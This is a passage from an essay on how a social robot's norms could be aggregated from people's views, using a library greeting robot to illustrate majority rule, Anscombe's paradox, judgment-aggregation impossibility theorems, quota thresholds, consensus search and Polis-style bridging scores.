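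The two main principles for choosing the constituency are to include everyone whose interests the decision affects or to include everyone who is subject to it. Miller generally prefers the second for governments, which can force people to obey. But he gives the example of a residents' association that plants trees and repaints buildings, where residents should have a say even though the association forces nobody to do anything. A library robot is more like the residents' association, because it gives visitors no orders but many of them have to hear it.

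Being affected by a decision doesn't always entitle someone to a vote on it. Miller points out that job applicants have a lot at stake in an appointment but don't sit on the selection committee. Their interests entitle them only to fair consideration. Similarly, the manufacturer may want the robot to talk as much as possible, but that doesn't entitle the company to take part in the library's survey. *Who Should Decide?* (2024) concludes that neither principle solves every case, while Lippert-Rasmussen and Bengtson (2021) argue that the general problem of who forms the voting group can be solved.

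Small differences in the group's boundary can decide the norm. Suppose the library surveys only people with a library card, and ten of the day visitors don't have one. That leaves 45 people in favour out of 90, exactly half, so the greeting no longer has a majority and the robot stays silent.

Researchers who collect norms also have to decide whom to include. To limit cultural bias, *RobotEQ-Video* used videos whose characters were Chinese and recruited Chinese annotators. The annotators were all university students familiar with robots and similar systems, so they may have differed from the people in the videos in age and occupation.

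*Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) draws on a survey of 25,422 people in 90 societies. On average, 70% of a society's respondents were students. Three measures of values from the survey correlated at 0.73 to 0.85 with the same measures from nationally representative samples, so the samples seem to capture differences between societies fairly well. But a different mix of respondents can change a society's majority on a particular norm without changing how that society compares with others. If 70 of the library's 100 respondents had been students, the majority would have forbidden the greeting.

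### Counting only the people present

A robot can ask whoever is present instead of relying on a fixed list of members. Pepper did this in Ayub and Wagner's campus experiment, where the local majority was one person, the experimenter. An agent can also learn norms by watching. *NormGym* (2026) puts a newcomer into a simulated community with a hidden norm and gives it 200 steps to work out the norm from how everyone behaves and which actions draw public punishment. In a real hall, this method would give the most influence to people willing to complain.

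Counting the people present lets the norm follow the mix in the hall, but the result can change from minute to minute. If five day visitors and five students are in the hall, the next person to arrive decides whether the robot greets people, and the one after that may undo the decision. A few friends could also change the result on purpose by coming in together.

Like weighting people by hours, this rule tends to entrench whatever the robot already does, because students who leave to escape the greetings are no longer counted. Counting everyone present over the past month would make the result more stable, but it would still leave out the students who had gone.

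### When most people lose on most norms

A robot needs many norms, and the obvious way to extend local majority is to take a separate majority on each one. Elizabeth Anscombe showed in *On Frustration of the Majority by Fulfilment of the Majority's Will* (1976) that most people can then be on the losing side for most of the norms. Suppose five people answer yes or no to three norms for the library robot.

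| Person | Greet visitors aloud | Announce closing time | Offer help unasked | Norms lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | 2 |
| 2 | No | No | No | 2 |
| 3 | No | Yes | Yes | 2 |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | 0 |
| 5 | Yes | No | Yes | 0 |
| Majority | Yes | No | Yes | |

Persons 1, 2 and 3 are a majority, but each is outvoted on two of the three norms. Baharav, Constantinescu and Wattenhofer (2025), in *Condorcet Winners and Anscombe's Paradox Under Weighted Binary Voting*, describe the paradox as a contest between two packages. If the library held a vote between the package of positions that won on each norm and its exact opposite, the opposite would win three to two.

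The paradox arises because persons 4 and 5 belong to the majority on every norm, while the third member of the majority changes from norm to norm. For more than half of the people to lose on more than half of the norms, more than a quarter of all the answers must be on the losing side. The paradox therefore can't occur if the majorities average at least 75%, but in the table every majority is 60%. *The Price of Majority Support* (2022) calls this condition the "Rule of Three-Fourth" and describes a stricter version for protecting smaller groups. For example, to prevent even a fifth of the people from losing on most norms, the majorities must average at least 90%.

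The paradox also can't occur if every pair of people disagrees on less than about 41% of the norms, according to *Computing the Best Policy That Survives a Vote* (2023). In the table, persons 2 and 3 disagree on two of the three norms, or about 67%.

The library can check for the paradox by counting how many of the adopted norms each person opposes. If most people oppose more than half of them, *The Price of Majority Support* suggests choosing the package closest to the majority's that most people support. In the table, reversing any one of the three decisions would work, because four people would then lose on only one norm each. But the remaining person, such as person 1 if the robot stopped greeting, would lose on all three, and the total number of losses would rise from six to seven.

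These methods treat all norms as equally important. Baharav and colleagues also consider people who weight the norms differently, such as a student who cares almost only about noise. They show that with as few as two different sets of weights, every package with majority support can be far from the norm-by-norm majorities.

### Tyranny of the majority and pluralistic ignorance

The library's day visitors can't be a losing majority if they always answer alike, because their 55 votes win every time. But the students may then lose on every norm where they disagree with the day visitors. Alexis de Tocqueville and John Stuart Mill worried about this kind of majority power in the nineteenth century, and robot ethicists have since raised it as an objection to robots that follow norms. If 51% of people want a norm and 49% reject it, a robot that follows it will behave wrongly according to almost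 half of the people it serves. Majorities have also supported terrible norms, including racial segregation. Fixed moral principles, like those that Olson and Forbus gave their norm learner, can rule out some of these norms, but they don't help students who want a quiet hall.

Another problem is pluralistic ignorance, in which many members of a group privately dislike a norm but go along with it because they think everyone else supports it. The psychologists Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller found that many American college students were less comfortable with heavy drinking on campus than they believed other students to be. A survey could therefore record a majority for a norm that most respondents would like to drop. In the library, the majority would disappear if just five day visitors had said yes because they thought everyone else liked the greeting, since support without them would be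 50 out of 100.

Robots can make the problem worse, because a robot that greets everyone all day makes it look as if people want greetings, and those who don't may conclude that they are alone. Requiring a larger majority wouldn't solve this, since an 80% majority can include feigned agreement just as a 55% majority can. The library could instead collect answers anonymously and ask each person both what they think and what they expect others to say. If most people privately dislike the greeting but expect others to like it, the library should be wary of the majority it found.

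Defenders of local majority reply that a robot that follows local norms is easier to predict. *Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms* (2023) gives the example of driving on the left or the right, where neither side is better but following the local norm prevents conflicts. This argument is strong when people mainly need everyone to do the same thing, but weaker for greetings, because the students care which norm the robot follows and would find a silent robot just as predictable.

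Local majority also gives everyone an equal say, in that each report counts once. Wodak describes a related egalitarian argument, that majority rule gives every voter the same chance of changing the result. But if the 55 day visitors agree on every question, the other 45 people can't change any result.

The rule is also easy to explain. A librarian can tell an annoyed student that 55 of the 100 people surveyed wanted the greeting, which is simpler than explaining a weighted mean or a belief function. *Fair Voting Methods as a Catalyst for Democratic Resilience* (2025) similarly notes that people value majority voting in elections for its clear decisions, but that it often represents diverse societies poorly.

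The most persuasive reply is that norms can vary from place to place. A student who dislikes the robot's greetings can study at the silent Central branch, which makes losing the vote at North easier to bear. This variation helps only people who have another suitable place nearby, and it doesn't help staff, who can't easily choose where they work.

Local majority favours a cohesive group that makes up just over half of the community, however strongly everyone else feels. Other rules that respect majorities share this weakness. *Obvious group manipulations in voting* (2026) notes that if a rule always selects an option that more than half of the voters rank first, a group of that size can force any outcome by ranking it first. In the library, the students can't change the result by explaining how badly the greetings disturb them unless they persuade at least five day visitors to stop supporting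 the greeting.

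## Keeping a set of linked norms consistent

Majority votes on linked statements can contradict each other, although votes on whether greeting is permissible and whether it is obligatory can't. Suppose the library gives each of its three groups one vote on each statement below.

| Group | The hall is a quiet area | The robot must not speak in quiet areas (general ban) | The robot must not speak in the hall (hall ban) |
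|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Day visitors | Yes | No | No |
| Staff | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each group's answers are consistent. The day visitors agree that the hall is a quiet area but think a robot may speak in some quiet areas, including this one. The staff want robots to stay silent in quiet areas but don't regard the hall as one. The majority's answers are inconsistent, because they accept that the hall is a quiet area and that robots may not speak in quiet areas, but reject a ban on robots speaking in the hall.

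The contradiction arises because a different pair of groups forms each majority. If every person had one vote instead, the day visitors, who number 55, would be the majority on all three statements, and the robot would follow their consistent answers.

Legal scholars first described the problem in court decisions. *Aggregating sets of judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) gives an example from that literature, in which a defendant is liable only if there was a valid contract and the defendant breached it. Two of three judges find a valid contract and two find a breach, but only one finds both. The defendant wins if the judges vote on liability and loses if they vote on the two issues separately. The general version of the problem is called the discursive dilemma.

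Dietrich and List use minimal inconsistent sets to explain which questions are at risk. These are sets of answers that contradict each other but become compatible when any one is removed. The quiet hall, the general ban and permission to speak in the hall form such a set, since any two of them are compatible. If every minimal inconsistent set has only two members, as with "not permissible" and "obligatory", majorities can't clash, because any two majorities share at least one person, who would have to hold both answers. Majorities can clash over a set of three, because three majorities may have no one in common.

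### List and Pettit's theorem

List and Pettit proved that the trouble is not specific to majority voting. They consider any set of questions that includes two separate statements and the claim that both are true, and they set four requirements:

- The rule accepts every profile in which each respondent's answers are complete and consistent.
- It treats respondents alike.
- It treats statements alike, so the verdict on each statement depends only on the answers to that statement, and in the same way for all of them.
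- The resulting set is complete and consistent, and it includes everything that follows from its members.

No rule meets all four requirements. Suppose the library asks whether the hall is a quiet area, whether the general ban holds, and whether both are true. With the groups' views as before, only the students say that both are true. Three claims then have exactly two supporters each: that the hall is a quiet area, that the general ban holds, and that they are not both true. A rule that treats all respondents alike and all statements alike must accept all three claims or reject all three. Accepting all three is a contradiction. Rejecting all three is also a contradiction, because the rule has to answer every question and so must accept that both statements are true while rejecting each one.

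The argument extends to any larger odd number of respondents if we add them in pairs, where each pair has one person who accepts both statements and one who rejects both. With an even number, half the respondents can accept a claim while the other half accept its negation. The rule must then accept both or neither.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* describes one of the later, stronger theorems. The theorem requires only that the rule decide each statement from the answers to that statement and respect unanimity, not that it treat respondents or statements alike. When the questions are sufficiently linked, the only rules that meet these conditions are dictatorships, which always adopt the same person's answers.

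A similar problem arises with numerical reports. Suppose each group says how many greetings an hour the robot should give, how long each should last, and how many seconds it should speak in total. The students say 10 greetings of 3 seconds (30 in total), the day visitors 60 of 2 seconds (120), and the staff 20 of 4 seconds (80). The medians are 20 greetings of 3 seconds and a total of 80 seconds, but 20 × 3 is 60. The means are 30 greetings of 3 seconds and a total of about 77 seconds, but 30 × 3 is 90. Dietrich and List's 2026 paper gives a similar economic example and extends the impossibility result to such cases.

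Despite these theorems, majority voting can still give consistent answers. List and Pettit describe a condition that ensures this, called unidimensional alignment. It holds if people can be lined up so that, for every statement, all those who say yes stand on one side of those who say no. With an odd number of people, the majority's answers then match those of the person in the middle, which are consistent. The library's groups can't line up this way. They could if a meeting persuaded the staff that robots may speak in some quiet areas, so that they answered no to all three statements. The order would then be students, day visitors, staff, and the majority would give the day visitors' answers. But discussion doesn't always bring people's views into line, so the library also needs a rule for when it fails.

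### Deciding principles first or cases first

One solution, the premise-based procedure, is to vote only on the general statements and derive the rest. Majorities accept that the hall is a quiet area and that the robot must not speak in quiet areas, so the robot must not speak in the hall. The students want this norm, but the other two groups reject it.

Voting on each point separately can even produce a decision that every member opposes. List and Pettit imagine three workers deciding whether to give up a pay rise to fund a safety measure. They should do so if, and only if, the danger is serious, the measure would work and the loss is bearable. Each worker doubts a different one of these points, so all three oppose the sacrifice. But each point has a two-to-one majority, so the group must approve it.

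Another problem with the library's two principles is that they can only lead to a ban. If a majority rejected either one, nothing would follow about the hall and the robot would stay silent by default, so the students would get a silent hall however anyone voted. For the votes to have any effect, the library would have to add a principle such as "the robot may speak wherever no norm forbids it".

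Under that principle, the other groups could get their way by misreporting. If the day visitors denied that the hall is a quiet area, that statement would lose its majority, the ban would no longer follow, and the robot could speak. The staff could do the same by rejecting the general ban. *Strategy-proof judgment aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2005) proves that if people care only about the final decision, voting on principles and voting directly on the conclusion give the same result once everyone votes strategically. Voting on principles gives people no reason to lie only if they care about the principles themselves. The students' win is therefore safe only if the other groups care about more than whether the robot speaks in the hall.

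The procedure is easier to defend if the reports are evidence about an existing norm. Suppose both principles are true and each respondent independently judges each one correctly 60% of the time. Only 36% of respondents will then accept both. In a large survey, majority votes on the principles would almost certainly be correct, but a direct vote on the hall would almost certainly be wrong.

The conclusion-based procedure does the opposite: the groups vote only on the concrete case. Two groups reject the hall ban, so the robot may speak. Nobody gains by misreporting, because each group's answer affects only the question it was asked. But the library learns nothing about quiet areas in general. It can conclude that at least one of the principles is wrong, but not which one. The robot therefore can't give visitors a reason for its behaviour and has no guidance for a corridor that wasn't on the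 questionnaire.

In this example, voting on principles favours the students and voting on cases favours the day visitors and staff, so whoever decides which statements count as principles has a lot of power over the result. List and Pettit point out that people often disagree about which statements are principles, because one person's premise may be another person's conclusion. A student might start from the general ban, while a day visitor might start from the conviction that a friendly greeting is fine and conclude that the ban is too broad.

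### Fixing an order of priority

Sequential rules generalise voting on principles first. The library puts the statements in order and holds a vote on each in turn. If earlier decisions already settle a statement, the library adopts the implied answer without a vote.

| Statement that comes last | Majority decisions on the other two | What they imply | Group whose answers win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hall ban | The hall is a quiet area, and the general ban holds | The robot must not speak in the hall | Students |
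| General ban | The hall is a quiet area, and the robot may speak there | The robot may speak in some quiet areas | Day visitors |
| Status of the hall | The general ban holds, and the robot may speak in the hall | The hall is not a quiet area | Staff |

Every group is outvoted on exactly one statement. If that statement comes last, the group gets all three of its answers, so whoever sets the order can choose which group wins without changing any reports.

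Sometimes nobody sets the order deliberately. If the library designated the hall a quiet area years ago and later adopted the general ban for other machines, those two decisions settled the robot's norm before anyone asked about greetings. List and Pettit give the example of a political party that votes for tax cuts in January and more defence spending in June. By September, its earlier decisions constrain what it can say about other spending.

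A robot can also apply priorities when it acts, without deleting any norms. In *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2018) give a simulated cleaning robot a weight for each norm: 40,000 for not letting people get injured, 200 for avoiding damage to itself, 5 for not talking to people who are speaking, and 1 for keeping rooms clean. If the robot can't obey all its norms, it suspends some of them for as short a time as possible and incurs a penalty based on their weights. A library robot told to greet every visitor and to make no sound while someone studies by the door could stop greeting visitors while a student is there and resume when the student leaves.

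This approach is more flexible than dropping the norm about greetings. But Kasenberg and Scheutz chose the weights themselves, and a library that did the same would be deciding which group's norms take priority. Weights also add up, so two lighter norms that the robot can obey together may outweigh a heavier one.

### Choosing the closest consistent set

Distance-based merging considers only consistent sets and chooses the one closest to everybody's reports. Computer scientists developed it for combining databases and experts' opinions. *Logic Based Merging* (Konieczny and Pino Pérez, 2011) sets out conditions that a good method should meet. The result must respect the known constraints, and if all the reports are compatible with each other and the constraints, it should simply combine them. The method must not favour either of two conflicting sources, and replacing a report with a logically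 equivalent one must not change the result. If two batches of reports, merged separately, have some best results in common, then merging all the reports together must give exactly those results. This last condition resembles the test with morning and afternoon respondents that Conitzer and Sandholm use for voting rules.

The usual distance between two sets of answers is the number of statements on which they differ. For each possible set, the library adds up the distances to the three groups' reports.

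| Set (quiet hall, general ban, hall ban) | Distance to students | Distance to day visitors | Distance to staff | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, yes, no (contradictory) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Yes, yes, yes | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Yes, no, no | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| No, yes, no | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| The other four sets | | | | 5 or 6 |

The majority's answers are closest to the groups' reports overall, but they contradict each other. That leaves a three-way tie between the groups' own answers. The Stanford Encyclopedia shows the same kind of tie in the court case. A version of the rule that first protects the group furthest from the result would also leave this tie, so the person who breaks ties decides whether the robot speaks.

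Ties are less likely when the groups differ in size. Suppose 40 people answer as the students do, 35 as the day visitors do and 25 as the staff do. The majorities are 75 for a quiet hall, 65 for the general ban and 60 against the hall ban. The smallest change that restores consistency is to reverse the narrowest majority, so the rule adopts the hall ban. The result matches the students' answers because they are the largest group, although 60 people disagree with them about the hall ban.

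The method can count one disagreement twice, as Duddy and Piggins pointed out in 2012. Suppose two people accept the general ban but disagree about whether the hall is a quiet area. They then also disagree about whether both statements are true, and the usual distance counts two disagreements. Extra questions can therefore change the library's result. Suppose the questionnaire also includes "the robot must not greet visitors aloud in the hall", and each group answers it as it answered the hall ban. The students' set now has a total distance of 6, while the day visitors' and staff's sets have 5 each. The tie is now only between sets that let the robot speak, although the groups' views haven't changed. Konieczny and Pino Pérez's condition about equivalent reports doesn't prevent this, because the extra statement isn't equivalent to anything already on the list.

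Distance-based merging also becomes hard to compute as the number of norms grows. Twenty yes-or-no norms allow about a million possible sets, and forty allow about a trillion. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes the average-voter rule, which takes less computation because it considers only the sets that respondents submitted and picks the one closest to the rest. At least one person therefore holds the complete set of norms the robot follows, which the numerical averages don't guarantee.

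### Who words the questions

The library can also change the result by leaving a question out. Dietrich (2006) shows this in *Judgment aggregation* with a cabinet whose three camps answer in the same pattern as the library's groups. If the library asks only about the status of the hall and the hall ban, majorities say that the hall is a quiet area and that the robot may speak there. If it asks only about the status of the hall and the general ban, the majority answers imply that the robot must be silent in the hall. Everyone answers honestly both times, and no contradiction appears in either set of majority answers.

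Dietrich proves that if a rule is fully protected against rewording and always produces a complete and consistent set, it must either ignore the reports or let one person decide everything. Dietrich (2016), in *Judgment aggregation and agenda manipulation*, similarly concludes that, for almost all sets of questions, a rule must let one person decide if it decides each statement separately and respects every consensus, including unstated ones.

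Respondents can also manipulate the result. Dietrich and List (2026) prove that when three or more questions are linked as they are here, no rule can always do all four of these things: give a consistent set, treat respondents alike, treat any two competing sets alike, and stop anyone from gaining by misreporting. The library can still limit the damage by publishing all the statements and the method for resolving contradictions before it collects answers.

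### When exceptions remove the contradiction

People often state a general norm and expect others to allow for exceptions. Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus (2024) develop a logic for this in *A Defeasible Deontic Calculus for Resolving Norm Conflicts*. Suppose your sister tells you not to help her cook and, weeks later, asks you to help with the vegetables. The later remark creates an exception, so you should help with the vegetables, but the ban still covers helping with the meat.

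The library's contradiction disappears if people meant the general ban to allow exceptions. The hall would still be a quiet area, but the robot would have to be silent only in the other quiet areas. The library can check by asking whether the robot must be silent in quiet areas other than the hall. The students and staff should say yes, because the general ban they accept implies it, and the day visitors might agree too. The robot would then have a consistent set of norms that lets it speak in the hall.

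The students would still lose, but they would lose less if the exception let the robot speak in the hall only when no one was studying near the door. The library would also have to keep exceptions few enough that the general ban still gave some guidance about new places.

Other apparent conflicts don't need an exception. "The robot must welcome every visitor" is consistent with "greeting aloud is optional" because the robot can welcome visitors by waving. Olson and colleagues point out that an obligation to do something doesn't make every way of doing it obligatory.

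Exceptions can't help when two norms cover the same behaviour in exactly the same situations, such as "the robot must greet visitors in the hall" and "the robot must not greet visitors in the hall". In that case, Olson and colleagues' logic gives priority to the later statement. This makes sense for one person who has changed their mind, the kind of case the logic is designed for, but much less sense for the library's groups, because the students' objections would lapse whenever the library surveyed the day visitors after them.

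### Linked principles in AI constitutions

Language model developers face a related problem when they write a constitution, a list of principles for the model to follow. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern and Micha, 2026) treats alignment as a problem of combining people's conflicting judgments. Much of the recent work on constitutions, though, is about how to apply a finished list.

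*Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026) treats each principle as a vote on which of two answers is better and compares several ways of combining the votes. One takes a simple majority. Another ranks the principles in a fixed order by how well they have predicted people's choices, then follows the highest-ranked one that applies. A third gives the whole constitution to a language model and lets it decide. If these methods disagree, the written principles do not fully determine the answer, and the result depends on which method the developer uses.

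Some constitutions try to close this gap with instructions for resolving conflicts. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) notes that documents from OpenAI and Anthropic include such instructions. Anthropic's also explains that its developers often prefer judgment to strict rules because strict rules can lead to bad results in situations nobody foresaw. Judgment lets a model make sensible exceptions, but it also lets the model decide which principle takes priority.

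*Arrow-Type Impossibility for Genuinely Modal Judgments* (2026) extends the impossibility results to statements about what is necessary or possible. Logicians often treat "obligatory" and "permissible" similarly, so such results may also matter for norms.

*Beyond Preferences* (2026) uses coherence as one criterion for evaluating constitutions. A constitution is coherent if all its principles can hold at once. Evaluators have to check the whole list together, because comparing principles two at a time would miss conflicts like the library's, where any two of the majority's answers are compatible but the full set is not.

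## Consensus thresholds

Majorities can contradict each other because a bare majority is a fairly weak requirement, and different majorities may have few people in common. The library can set a stricter requirement with a quota rule, which adopts a norm only if a set share of respondents, called the threshold, back it. Majority rule is a quota rule with a threshold just above 50%, and unanimity is one with a threshold of 100%.

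*Judgment Aggregation by Quota Rules* (Dietrich and List, 2007) shows that only quota rules have all five of these properties. They work for every profile of complete and consistent answers, treat respondents alike, and decide each statement only from the answers to that statement. They never drop a statement because it gained a supporter, and there is no statement that they always accept or always reject.

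The table shows what the library gets from its 100 reports, if a day visitor's +1 counts as a yes to "should greet".

| Threshold | Should greet (55) | May greet (70) | Must not greet (30) | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than half | Adopted | Adopted | No | Greets |
| Two thirds | No | Adopted | No | May greet or not |
| Three quarters | No | No | No | Stays silent by default |

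With a two-thirds threshold, the robot may greet but is not instructed to. With a three-quarters threshold, the survey produces no norm, and the robot stays silent only because the library set silence as the default before the survey.

### The default as a hidden threshold

If the library had made greeting the default, it would take 75 people backing a ban to stop the robot. Only the 30 students back one, so the robot would greet everyone. The same reports and threshold lead to opposite behaviour depending on the default, so whoever sets the default decides every question on which neither side reaches the threshold.

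Under Dietrich and List's conditions, with 100 respondents, a statement and its negation can't both pass if their thresholds add up to more than 100, and at least one always passes if the thresholds add up to 101 or less. If the total is 101, exactly one passes and no default is needed. For example, if "may greet" needs 75 supporters, "must not greet" needs 26 to bring the total to 101. A library that requires a three-quarters majority and otherwise keeps the robot silent is in effect letting any 26 people ban the greeting.

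That may be a sensible rule. Greetings interrupt people, so the library might reasonably accept many missed greetings to avoid a few unwelcome ones. But it should be willing to justify the number 26, which is harder than justifying a phrase like "broad consensus".

Another reason for a high threshold is that surveys are imprecise. If the 100 respondents were a random sample, 55 supporters would be compatible with about 45% to 65% support among all visitors, so the library couldn't be confident that most people want the greeting. A threshold of two thirds would exclude that case, but results near two thirds are also uncertain. The 70 respondents who say the robot may greet are compatible with 61% to 79% support among all visitors, so "may greet" might have passed by chance.

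On any one statement, a quota rule is as hard to manipulate by misreporting as local majority, but it is much easier for the person who picks the threshold to manipulate. Someone who has seen the counts of 55 and 70 can get any of the three results in the table by choosing one half, two thirds or three quarters, all of which sound reasonable. The library should therefore fix the threshold and the default before it collects the reports.

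A quota also differs from the 0.9 cut-off in Olson and Forbus's norm learner, which a lead of seven reports can pass regardless of population size.

### How high the threshold must be

A high enough threshold prevents contradictions between linked norms. How high it must be depends on the minimal inconsistent sets described in the previous section, whose members clash only when all of them are present. Let k be the number of statements in the largest such set. Dietrich and List show that if every statement has the same threshold, any threshold above (k − 1)/k keeps the result consistent.

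To prove this, suppose n people each give consistent answers, and the library adopts only statements that more than (k − 1)/k of them accept. For each adopted statement, fewer than n/k people fail to accept it. If the adopted statements contradicted each other, some k or fewer of them would form a minimal inconsistent set. Fewer than k × n/k = n people would fail to accept one or more statements in that set. At least one person would therefore accept the whole set, which is impossible because everyone's answers are consistent.

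A threshold of exactly (k − 1)/k does not guarantee consistency. If the respondents split into k equal groups and each group rejects a different member of a k-member inconsistent set, every member gets exactly that share. This happened with the library's three groups when each had one vote. The largest inconsistent set there has three members (the hall is a quiet area, robots must not speak in quiet areas, the robot may speak in the hall), and two of the three groups supported each one. A threshold of "at least two thirds" therefore adopts all three and makes the norm set inconsistent. A threshold of "more than two thirds" adopts none of them, because with three votes it requires unanimity.

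Counting people gives the rule more information. In the earlier profile, in which 40 people answered like the students, 35 like the day visitors and 25 like the staff, 75 people said that the hall is a quiet area, 65 accepted the general ban and 60 thought the robot may speak in the hall. With a threshold of 67, the library adopts only the statement that the hall is a quiet area. This avoids a contradiction but leaves the robot without a norm about speaking, so it stays silent by default, although 60 people would let it speak.

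The original numbers of 55, 30 and 15 lead to a different problem. Here 85 people say the hall is a quiet area and 70 say the robot may speak there, so both statements pass. Together they imply that the general ban is false, but the rule doesn't adopt that conclusion because only 55 people reject the ban. Dietrich and List prove that when k is three or more, unanimity is the only uniform threshold at which the rule always adopts the consequences of its own decisions. The library could add the missing conclusion by hand without causing a contradiction, but that norm would be 12 votes short of the library's own threshold.

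A threshold above the bound also limits the power of whoever sets the order of votes. Under sequential majority voting, that person could choose which group won. With the higher threshold, changing the order can't turn a yes into a no, but it can still determine whether a question gets an answer. If the library first votes on the hall and on speaking there, the general ban is automatically rejected. If it votes on the general ban first, neither side reaches 67 and the question stays open.

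The thresholds can differ, as long as the thresholds within each minimal inconsistent set add up to more than n × (size − 1). The library could therefore require 67 supporters for each of the three clashing statements and 34 for each of their negations, and it would always get a complete and consistent set. In the profile of 40, 35 and 25, this rule decides that the hall is a quiet area, that there is no general ban, and that the robot must still stay silent in the hall. No respondent gave that combination of answers, and the requirement to stay silent passes with 40 supporters.

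Dietrich and List give a more extreme example, in which a government decides whether a country has weapons of mass destruction, whether such weapons would call for action, and whether to act. Under the only thresholds that always produce complete and consistent answers, the government concludes that the weapons exist only if every member agrees, but a single member can commit it to action. They call this rule "questionable".

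The required level of support rises with k, the number of statements in the largest minimal inconsistent set. It is more than 80% when k is five and more than 90% when k is ten. Adding questions to the library's survey can increase k, so the old threshold may no longer guarantee a consistent norm set.

The proof also assumes that everyone answers every question. Suppose the library asks the day visitors only whether the hall is a quiet area, the students only about the general ban, and the staff only whether the robot may speak in the hall. All three statements get 100% support, but together they are contradictory.

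### Creating agreement by narrowing the context

Unanimity always gives a consistent norm set, but usually a small one. In *Multi-user Norm Consensus*, Serramia, Criado and Luck (2024) try to enlarge it by looking for the contexts in which everyone agrees. In their example, three co-workers meet in a room with a smart assistant that can share data but knows only some of their preferences.

| | Sharing files | Sharing voice recordings | Sharing anything, with notification |
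|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Appropriate | Inappropriate | Unknown |
| Ben | Appropriate | Unknown | Unknown |
| Claire | Unknown | Unknown | Appropriate |

The contexts are nested, since voice recordings are one kind of file. The method applies each person's approval of a general context to the narrower contexts inside it, unless that person has objected to the narrower one. Ben's approval of sharing files therefore covers voice recordings. Anna approved sharing files but objected to sharing voice recordings. Taken literally, these answers contradict each other, so the method narrows her approval to files other than voice recordings.

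It then looks for contexts whose combination everyone approves of. Anna and Ben approve of sharing files other than voice recordings, and Claire approves of sharing when the assistant notifies people. All three approve if both conditions hold, so the assistant gets one norm, which allows it to share files other than voice recordings if it notifies the co-workers.

No single context in the table had everyone's approval. Agreement appears because approval carries over into narrower contexts, so each added condition can bring in more people without losing those who already agreed. In the library, if the students accepted greetings when nobody is studying near the door, the robot would have a unanimous norm for that case, because the day visitors and staff already approve of greetings in general.

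Serramia and colleagues prove that their method finds a set of norms with three properties:

- *Preference alignment*: every norm comes from a consensus, so it never permits something that a user considers inappropriate or forbids something that a user considers appropriate.
- *Maximal regulation*: whenever the users' known preferences add up to a consensus about a situation, some norm covers it.
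- *Minimality*: no smaller set of norms covers the same situations, which favours general norms over long lists of special cases.

These guarantees don't cover situations in which people disagree, and the method sets no norm for them. For example, Anna objects to sharing voice recordings, but Ben approves of sharing files, which counts as approving of sharing recordings. The assistant therefore has no norm on sharing recordings, and the manufacturer's default applies, whereas a rule that let one person's prohibition decide would forbid sharing them. The method also produces only permissions and prohibitions, since an action can be appropriate without being required.

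The guarantees depend on the assumption that approval passes down. Ben said nothing about voice recordings and may not have thought of them. If Anna missed the meeting, the method would use Ben's remark about files to let the assistant share voice recordings with notification. A careful designer would ask about the sensitive cases directly.

Narrowing can also make a norm useless. If one visitor accepts greetings only in the daytime and another only at night, the method can combine these into a permission to greet when it is both day and night. Serramia and colleagues suggest adding constraints to rule out impossible combinations. A less obvious problem is a norm that applies too rarely to make a practical difference, such as a permission to greet when the hall is almost empty.

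The search is a version of the set cover problem, which can take a very long time to solve in the worst case. In tests on 4,200 artificial problems with 100 contexts and five users, a laptop found each consensus in about 0.04 seconds on average and never took more than 0.9 seconds. Five users is realistic for a meeting or a family but not for a library.

Even with many users, a single objection prevents a norm. Serramia and colleagues say that designers can relax the constraint that everyone must approve, for example by requiring approval from a set number of users. But before that constraint applies, the search discards every context that anyone finds inappropriate. Changing the constraint alone would therefore allow a norm when some users haven't answered, but still not when anyone objects. To outvote the students, the library would also have to put the contexts they object to back into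 the search.

### Requiring agreement in every group

A threshold can apply to groups as well as individuals. A well-known example is Polis, an online platform for public consultations that has informed policy on ridesharing in Taiwan. Participants submit short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on each other's. Polis maps participants in two dimensions according to how they vote and divides them into clusters. The Computational Democracy Project, which makes Polis, describes these clusters on its page *Opinion Groups* as sets of participants who tend to agree with each other, and says that they help to reveal common ground.

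Polis looks for that common ground by multiplying together the share of people in each group who agree with a statement, a measure called group-informed or group-aware consensus. For "the robot may greet visitors", all the day visitors and staff agree and none of the students do, so the score is 1 × 1 × 0 = 0. Polis also adds one imaginary "agree" and one imaginary "disagree" to each group, so that small groups don't produce extreme rates. This changes the score to 0.98 × 0.94 × 0.03, or about 0.03, which is still low despite 70% overall support. "The robot must not greet visitors" scores about 0.001, so neither norm would pass a serious threshold and the default applies again.

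Because no group's share can exceed 1, a score of at least 0.7 guarantees that at least 70% of every group agrees. But the score falls as the number of groups rises, and Polis's software chooses that number. A statement that 80% of each group supports scores 0.64 with two groups, 0.51 with three and 0.33 with five.

*The Structure of Bridging* (Blair, de Raaij and colleagues, 2026) compares this score with the one used by Remesh, a similar platform that the United Nations has used in Libya. Remesh usually starts from groups that the organisers define, such as Israelis and Palestinians, and scores a statement by its lowest approval rate in any group. The two scores can rank statements differently. Suppose the library's day visitors and staff form one group of 70 and the students another of 30, and two proposals each have 60 supporters.

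| Supporters | Polis (product) | Remesh (minimum) |
|---|---|---|
| 42 of the 70, 18 of the 30 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| 30 of the 70, 30 of the 30 | 0.43 | 0.43 |

Remesh gives a higher score to the proposal with equal rates of support in both groups, while Polis gives a higher score to the one with equal numbers of supporters, because group size does not affect how the product ranks proposals. A small, united group therefore has a lot of influence on a Polis score.

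Both scores depend heavily on where the group boundaries lie. If the students were spread evenly over two clusters instead of forming their own, "may greet" would have 70% support in each and score 0.49 instead of almost zero. Blair and colleagues found a real case in data from 2,836 voters in the 2007 French presidential election, who marked every candidate they approved of. Of these voters, 47% approved of François Bayrou, a centrist, but Polis's method ranked him 11th out of 12 candidates for common ground because of how it happened to cluster the voters.

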